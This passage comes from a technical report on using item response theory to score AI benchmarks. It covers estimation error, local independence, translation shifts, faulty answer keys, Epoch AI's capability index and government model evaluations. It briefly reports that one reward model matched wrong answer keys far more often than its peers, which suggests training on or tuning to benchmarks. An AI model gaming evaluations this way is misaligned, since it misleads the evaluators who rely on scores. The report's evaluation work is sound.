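A calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the source models' abilities are known and follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The standard error of its estimated discrimination is about 0.76 with 12 source models, 0.38 with 48 and 0.20 with 172. If true discriminations have a standard deviation of 0.4 around 1, assuming they all equal 1 gives a typical error of 0.4. Estimating them separately gives a smaller error only with more than about 43 source models, and some of the items Truong and colleagues analysed had answers from only 30. A prior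 that pulls each estimate towards the average discrimination would do better than either method.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used results from even fewer language models, with 12 models tested on 41,871 items. It fitted a 4PL model, which adds an upper limit to the chance of success on each item. Each item's four values therefore had to be estimated from at most 12 answers. Four standard estimation methods reached AUCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on held-out answers. A neural network estimating the same values reached 0.85, probably because all the items share its weights, which prevents extreme estimates.

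An earlier neural method that estimates only difficulty also reached 0.85, so the other three values did not measurably improve the predictions. Zhou and colleagues did not report a standard Rasch fit, so the comparison does not show how much of the standard methods' poor result came from estimating four values. They also report that their method gave the most stable rankings when they split the test data in two, with a Kendall's τ of 1.00, compared with 0.97 for most of the other methods. With 12 models, which form 66 pairs, this difference amounts to a single swapped pair.

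Item discriminations may also fail to carry over to new conditions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fits item response models separately in each language, using results from about 100 language models on two translated benchmarks. Within a language, adding a discrimination parameter and then a guessing parameter usually improved the fit. But the rank correlation between languages was only about 0.1 for item discriminations, compared with about 0.5 for difficulties. Within a language, estimates from two halves of the set of language models agreed well, so noise does not fully explain the low correlation.

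This instability affects item selection. In the same study, the researchers selected the most informative half of the items in each MMLU subject area and ranked held-out models by their accuracy on that half. The median rank correlation with the full set was 1.00 when they selected items with the Rasch model, 0.83 with 2PL and 0.69 with 3PL, compared with about 0.7 for random selection. On MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems, all the methods gave between 0.95 and 0.97. An evaluator with a hundred source models or fewer therefore has good reason to start with the Rasch model and adopt a richer one only if it predicts hidden answers better.

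### Local independence

The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends testing local independence with residuals. A residual is a model's mark on an item minus p, its predicted chance of solving that item, so a model that solves an item with p = 0.7 has a residual of 0.3. If two items are locally independent, their residuals should be uncorrelated across models. But if two items depend on the same difficult passage, a model that does better than predicted on one will tend to do better than predicted on the other.

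Even a weak correlation becomes important in a long test. Suppose that n items each give the same information, and that the average correlation between the residuals of two items is r. The variance of the sum of the residuals is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be under independence. The test gives only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent items. As n grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

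| Average residual correlation | 50 items | 500 items | 5,000 items | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48 | 334 | 833 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 83 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a correlation of 0.01 between items, going from 500 items to 5,000 adds little information. This limit applies only if the new items correlate with the old ones as strongly as the old ones correlate with each other. If the correlation comes from shared passages, the limit applies to adding more questions about the same passages, but questions about new passages lower the average correlation and so keep adding information.

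Correlations this small are hard to measure. With 100 source models, the correlation between two items has a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over the 19,900 pairs in a set of 200 items reduces this to 0.0007 at best, so an evaluator could barely distinguish 0.001 from zero. A small pilot therefore can't reliably predict when adding items to a benchmark will stop being useful.

Evaluators also can't tell from residual correlations alone what caused them. In the example with mathematics and coding, the mathematics items' residuals would correlate because some models are especially good at mathematics, even if every item was written separately. Evaluators have to read the items to decide whether to treat the correlated ones as a single cluster or estimate another ability for each model.

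### The same difficulty for every model

IRT assumes that an item has the same difficulty for all models. This assumption fails when two groups of models with the same ability have different chances of success on an item, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. A difference in average ability between the groups is not a violation, so the analyst has to match the groups on ability before comparing their results on the item.

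The multilingual study applied this idea to translations. It used 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 models on Global MMLU, with 400 questions in each of seven languages. Some languages are harder for the models overall. To avoid mistaking this for a change in particular items, the researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages to put each language's difficulties on the English scale. They then tested whether each of the other items was easier or harder than in English.

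| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items with a significant shift, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of shift, in logits | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili had the highest share of shifted items on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. A shift of 1.14 logits changes a 50% chance of a correct answer to 76% or 24%, depending on its direction. Estimation error cannot explain shifts of this size, because with 102 models it would produce an average apparent shift of only about 0.25 logits for items of medium difficulty.

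Translation affects ability estimates less than these figures suggest, because items that become harder can offset items that become easier. An average shift of 1.14 logits in either direction corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the shifts are independent and average zero, scoring a model on 50 translated items using the English difficulties adds an error of about 0.2 logits, while chance variation in the model's answers adds about 0.3. But the translation error, like calibration error, is the same for every model scored on those 50 items. The study's models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may have less trouble with translated questions.

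Stewart and colleagues looked for similar differences between developers. They grouped models by overall refusal ability and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on each HarmBench item. A handful of items showed a difference, but most of these differences disappeared when the team instead matched models on their ability to refuse the same kind of request, as one would expect if HarmBench measures several abilities. If one developer's models are relatively good at refusing copyright requests, every copyright item will look biased in their favour after matching on overall ability. With groups this small, however, the test could easily have missed real differences.

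How a model was trained can also make some items unusually easy for it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models, including six reward models, which developers train to score answers by how much people would prefer them. The reward models did better than their own average on benchmarks about preferences and worse on mathematics questions with fixed answers. These deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where ability has a standard deviation of 1 across all the models. A single ability estimate therefore understates how good reward models are at the task they were trained for. Models that share a base model can share such strengths, and leaked questions are also unusually easy for models that trained on them.

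### Faulty items

Some items fit badly because they contain errors. If an item's answer key is wrong, strong models choose the right option and get no credit, while weak models sometimes choose the listed option by mistake. Scores on the item then fall as ability rises.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to find questions that may be faulty. If success on every question rises with a single ability, then models that solve one question should be more likely to solve any other. Each question's correlations with every other question and with the total score should therefore be zero or positive. Questions with low or negative correlations are suspect. The check requires only the response matrix, not estimates of ability or difficulty, and takes about a minute for 1,000 questions.

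They applied the method to nine benchmarks and had people with relevant knowledge, including two licensed medical professionals, review the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark where it worked best, 84% of these were faulty. A random sample would also contain faulty items. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, a review of the first 100 questions found about 30% invalid, nearly all because of the automatic marking. One answer is a total in dollars, and the marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A random 50 would therefore contain about 15 faulty items by the same definition. The method still saves much of the reviewers' time, but less than it would if faults were rare.

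The method worked better with more models and with models from more developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They also show that a sound item can correlate negatively with others if it draws on a different ability. Deleting every flagged item without reading it would therefore remove flawed items but also narrow the range of abilities the benchmark tests.

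Land and Bikel use the 4PL model to test whether an item's answer key is wrong. They fit each item's curve twice, once with the chance of matching the key approaching 100% as ability grows and once with it approaching zero. If the second curve fits the answers better, the key is probably wrong. They tested 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and examined the 200 most suspicious. Of those with a clear best answer, 95% had a wrong key.

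Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key did nearly as well, at 91.5%, so most of the signal comes from that disagreement and the IRT curve adds little. The figures also depend on GPT-5.4, a language model that labeled keys as wrong after weighing the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, the method will flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 may also label it as wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 tested models barely changed the results, but the others could still share its mistakes.

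Faulty items damage the scores of strong models most. On the 50-item easy form from earlier, a model with an ability of 3 should get about 49 right. One wrong answer key on an item of difficulty −1 takes almost exactly one point off its score, which lowers its estimated ability to about 2.3. The same error lowers the score of a model with an ability of 0 by at most 0.7 points on average, and its estimated ability by less than 0.1 logits. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before researchers removed faulty questions and second afterwards.

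A model is unlikely to match wrong answer keys unless it has seen them, so these keys can also help detect exposure to a benchmark. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the flagged keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlaps with the benchmarks or tuned it to do well on them. The training data are not public, so nobody outside the company can tell which.

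### Repeating every question

People remember questions they have seen, so asking someone the same question again adds little information about their chance of answering it correctly. Testers have to infer that chance from one answer per question. A language model with no memory between sessions can answer the same question hundreds of times. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that evaluators can therefore directly estimate p, the probability of a correct answer, for each model and question, and check whether a table of these estimates has the structure that the Rasch model requires.

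That structure is additivity: the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. Suppose that repeated questioning gives these success rates:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 82% | 80% | 50% |
| Model Q | 73% | 60% | 38% |
| Model R | 62% | 35% | 27% |

P is the best model on every item and R the worst, and item 1 is the easiest for every model. The table nevertheless contradicts additivity. P does better on item 2 (80%) than Q does on item 1 (73%), and Q does better on item 3 (38%) than R does on item 2 (35%). If the chance of success rises with θ − b, then

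θP − b₂ > θQ − b₁ and θQ − b₃ > θR − b₂

Adding the two inequalities cancels θQ and b₂ and leaves θP − b₃ > θR − b₁. P should therefore do better on item 3 than R does on item 1, but P scores 50% and R scores 62%, so no rising curve of any shape can fit these data.

These rates come from a 2PL model in which item 2 has twice the discrimination of the other two items. Failing the test therefore rules out the Rasch model but not 2PL, which can still give invariant abilities if its discriminations are right. If the ranking of the AI models also changed from one item to another, no single-ability latent-trait model would fit, and evaluators would need a model with several abilities or a narrower benchmark.

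To test a whole table, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests keeping θ − b but replacing the logistic curve with one that can take any shape that never falls. If this fits well where the Rasch model did not, only the logistic shape was wrong. If large errors remain, additivity fails. The more flexible curve always fits at least as well as the logistic one, so the evaluator should also check whether giving each item its own discrimination improves the fit.

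The test needs many answers, because separating rates of 38% and 35% by two standard errors requires each model to answer its question about 2,000 times. Fitting the whole table at once needs fewer repeats because it pools many such comparisons, but it would still be too expensive for long agent tasks. Repeating a question also adds no information if a model always gives the same answer. Takayama and Shimizu add that separate sessions make independent answers easier to obtain but do not guarantee them.

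*Zipbench* (2026) reports a simpler check with repeated answers from 20 language models on four benchmarks. Success rates fell as items became harder, which the study interprets as support for a single ability. But each point on its curves averages over items of similar difficulty, which can hide differences between subjects. The model that is strong in mathematics and weak in coding would also produce a falling curve if both subjects had items at every level of difficulty. The check supports the assumption that harder items are harder on average for every model, but this assumption is weaker than additivity.

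An evaluator can also make almost any table additive by deleting the items that don't fit, so a pass means little unless the evaluator had independent reasons for the deletions. Additivity also doesn't show which ability the items measure. If models have memorised a coding benchmark's solutions to different degrees, their results may fit the Rasch model perfectly but measure memorisation instead of coding ability.

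## Latent-trait scoring in working evaluation programmes

School surveys have relied on IRT for decades because no pupil has time to answer every question. PISA and the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) divide a large pool of questions among overlapping booklets, so each pupil answers only part of the pool. IRT then puts all the pupils on one scale. These surveys report averages for countries and other groups, so random errors in individual ability estimates matter little. These errors matter more when AI evaluators use IRT to rank individual models.

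### Safeguards in school surveys

Children in ECLS-K, a US government survey that follows them from kindergarten, take each test in two stages. According to *Data Collected Through the ECLS-K*, a guide from the National Center for Education Statistics, all children first take the same routing test in each subject. Their results determine which second-stage test they take, so no child answers every question.

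Suppose the routing test has ten questions of difficulty 0, and the second stage has either twenty questions of difficulty −1 or twenty of difficulty 1. A child with an ability of −1 can expect 2.7 right answers on the routing test and ten on the easier form. A child with an ability of 1 can expect 7.3 right answers on the routing test and ten on the harder form. Their expected second-stage scores are equal, and only the shared routing questions show that one form is harder than the other.

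AI evaluations seldom have a planned link of this kind. In the survey, only a child's answers to the routing questions determine which questions the child is not given, and analysts can include those answers in the calibration. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that gaps in AI records also follow a pattern. These gaps, however, arise from release dates and evaluators' choices, which the response matrix may not record.

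Surveys also have far more test takers. For a question of medium difficulty, the earlier formula gives a standard error in the difficulty estimate of about 0.07 logits with 1,000 pupils and 0.37 with 35 models, the number in the US government evaluations described below. Testing conditions are more uniform too, because a trained assessor tests each young child individually and reads the questions from a computer's prompts.

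Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, contrasts how test developers and benchmark developers write questions. Test developers define the trait first and then try to rule out other explanations for differences in scores. Benchmark developers tend to collect a very large number of questions instead. This makes random error small, but no number of questions can prove that a benchmark covers all of "mathematical reasoning". Calibration also requires many test takers, so Federiakin considers it generally infeasible for a team tracking a single specialised model on its own benchmark.

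### Stored difficulties in HELM

A team with a single model can still use IRT if someone else has calibrated the questions. In 2025, Truong and colleagues published Rasch difficulties for 22 HELM datasets and built adaptive testing into HELM's software. An evaluator can estimate a new model's ability on these datasets from a small number of questions.

As a demonstration, they tested Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out of the calibration, on Civil Comments. After each of the first 200 questions, they compared the model's estimated ability with the estimate from the whole dataset. The mean squared error was much lower with adaptive selection than with random selection. This demonstration covers only one model and one dataset. Both estimates also used the same stored difficulties, so the comparison could not reveal errors in them.

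HELM's problem is mainly cost. Adaptive testing saves questions by giving models unequal sets, and the stored difficulties make the results comparable again.

### Epoch AI's index of whole benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI has a different problem. It wants to track progress over many years, but a single benchmark is useful for only a few of them. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models get almost everything right on the commonsense test WinoGrande. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treat each benchmark as if it were one item:

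expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the same as 2PL, except that it predicts a percentage instead of the chance of answering one question correctly.

A benchmark's slope depends partly on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks have a Rasch difficulty of 0, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 raises its expected score from 50% to 73%. If half the tasks are at −2 and half at 2, the score rises only to 61%, which matches a slope of 0.45 instead of 1. On Epoch AI's current scale, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

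Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. Models tested on several benchmarks linked those benchmarks to one another. Epoch AI says the current index uses 41 benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because they wanted to include a wide range of tasks and difficulties, and many developers publish only an average score. They acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

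Suppose that two benchmarks each have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and that a model scores 73% on the first and 50% on the second. The least-squares fit Ho and colleagues used gives an estimated capability of 0.47, ignoring a small penalty on large values. If the first benchmark were published as two halves and the model scored 73% on each, the estimate would rise to 0.64. A Rasch fit to the individual questions would give the same estimate before and after the split. The least-squares fit also counts the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU as one score, the same as a benchmark with a few dozen questions.

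Ho and colleagues checked the index against an outside measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models. On the rest, the line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is evidence that the index measures more than success on its own benchmarks. But newer models are better on almost every measure, so any two measures of progress would correlate to some extent.

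The results also show specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.1 (166 to 164) but a lower software score (164 to 167).

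Updating the scores can easily erase a two-point lead. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* an overall score of 166 for Fable 5.1, up from 164. New benchmark results or a new fit could cause such a change, because every score helps determine the benchmark difficulties used to score all the models.

Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian model in 2026. The original error bars showed how far a model's capability estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they didn't express a probability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

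The new method still needs a workaround for perfect scores. It assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. Under this distribution, a score affects the capability estimate through its log odds. These are 4.6 for a score of 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%, so the choice of limit can change the estimate substantially. Tim H (2026) reports this sensitivity in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

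Measuring the speed of progress is harder than ranking models, because a one-point gain must represent the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But when they applied the same procedure to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Government guidance and evaluations

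NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works with single questions. (NIST had apparently renamed it CAISSI by November 2026, judging by NIST's 2026 publication *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.) *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the longer publication behind the NIST summary mentioned earlier, demonstrates generalized linear mixed models. In their simplest form for right-or-wrong answers, these are Rasch models that treat question difficulties as random draws from a larger population.

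NIST found that mixed models and simpler methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond, but the mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Those narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data. For accuracy on the fixed benchmark, the usual formula gave intervals that were too wide, because it treats variation between questions as error even when the evaluator has asked every question.

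Mixed models also estimate how much of the variation in scores is between questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Performance varied more between questions on the penguin task, and more between repeated answers to the same question on the fallacy task. Repeating questions would therefore reduce error more on the fallacy task. Future Ethics reports that the guidance favours mixed models when a benchmark is not very large and evaluators have tested many models.

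CAISI uses the Rasch model in its evaluations of new models. For its report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted it to 35 models' results on the tasks in 16 benchmarks. It rescaled the ability estimates so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, which makes one logit about 174 points. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should be about 14 times as high.

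The published results include a real case of unequal question sets. Technical problems affected GPT-5.4 mini's run on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and the report gives no score for it there. Averaging the other published scores shows the effect:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the eight benchmarks with results for both | 75.4% | 72.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | No result |
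| Average of all available results | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| CAISI's IRT score, with 95% interval | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

DeepSeek V4 has a higher average than the other model on the benchmarks they share, but a lower average when its result on a hard ninth benchmark is included. Item response theory (IRT) puts DeepSeek V4 ahead again, by 51 points. That lead is still uncertain, because its 95% margin of error is about 54 points if the errors in the two models' scores are independent.

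CAISI also used IRT to estimate DeepSeek V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, from the model's results on some of them. The estimate was 32%. Researchers have tested this kind of full-score prediction on leaderboard data, and CAISI used it in a government report.

CAISI's scale still depends on how it groups tasks, even though it fits them individually. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area. If it split one of two benchmarks in an area into two, that benchmark's share of the area's weight would rise from a half to two thirds. Without these weights, the 489 problems in SWE-Bench Verified would count far more than the 30 in one of the mathematics benchmarks. Both weighting the tasks and leaving them unweighted involve a judgement about what overall capability should include.

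That judgement affects the verdict on DeepSeek V4. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed similarly to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. V4 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but 14 to 17 points lower on hacking, one software benchmark and ARC-AGI-2. Correcting for difficulty cannot settle which subjects should count. Researchers remove results at random in most experiments on subsets, so those experiments don't measure how much a developer's choice of benchmarks matters.

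Replacing old benchmarks creates another kind of gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) keeps results from older benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro in the fit and links them to newer benchmarks through models with results on both. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) on the overall scale and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the cyber scale.

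Latent-trait estimates still depend on test conditions. CAISI fixed the token budgets and the agent software but used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. A Rasch model fitted to the lower scores would give a lower ability estimate, although the difference came from the prompt.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on the cyber scale using results from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The other models had results on more tasks of more kinds, so K3 has a wider confidence interval. However, a Rasch interval does not account for the possibility that K3 is unusually good or bad at this one kind of task.

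A separate test gave some reassurance. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 also scored between GLM-5.2 and the strongest US models on ExploitBench.

### Monitoring four versions of GPT-3.5

Evaluators can also use a fixed scale to monitor a model that its developer keeps updating. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published by UK AISI, reports that IRT can detect when a company changes the model behind an interface. A change in the ability estimate can be a warning sign, and so can an improbable pattern of answers, such as failing easy items and passing much harder ones.

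In their preprint, for example, Truong and colleagues estimated the safety of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, where a higher ability means safer behaviour. They date version 0125 to January 25, 2023, and conclude that safety improved until June 2023 and then fell in November.

The date is wrong by a year. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), dated January 25, 2024, announces gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 for the following week. The version names contain a month and a day but no year, which may explain the mistake. The correct order is:

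| Version | Date | Ability | Chance of a safe answer on an item of difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 0613 | June 2023 | 0.99 | 73% |
| 1106 | November 2023 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0125 | January 2024 | −0.63 | 35% |

The large improvement in early 2023 disappears, leaving a small rise from March to June, followed by a decline that continued into 2024. Between versions 0613 and 0125, the odds of a safe answer fell by a factor of five.

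Many users would have experienced this decline all at once. OpenAI announced that it would move anyone using the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" directly from 0613 to 0125 two weeks after 0125 launched. In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned more accurate formatting and a bug fix for non-English text, but not a change in safety.

Truong and colleagues give no standard errors for the four abilities. If each standard error were 0.23 logits, roughly what their 95% reliability target requires, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 0.33. The rise of 0.20 could then easily be due to chance, while the total fall of 1.62 would be about five standard errors. With answers to all of AIR-Bench's more than 5,000 questions, the standard errors would be far smaller.

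If all four versions answered the same questions, their plain averages would have shown the same order. Neither method could have shown that the release date was wrong, because neither uses it.
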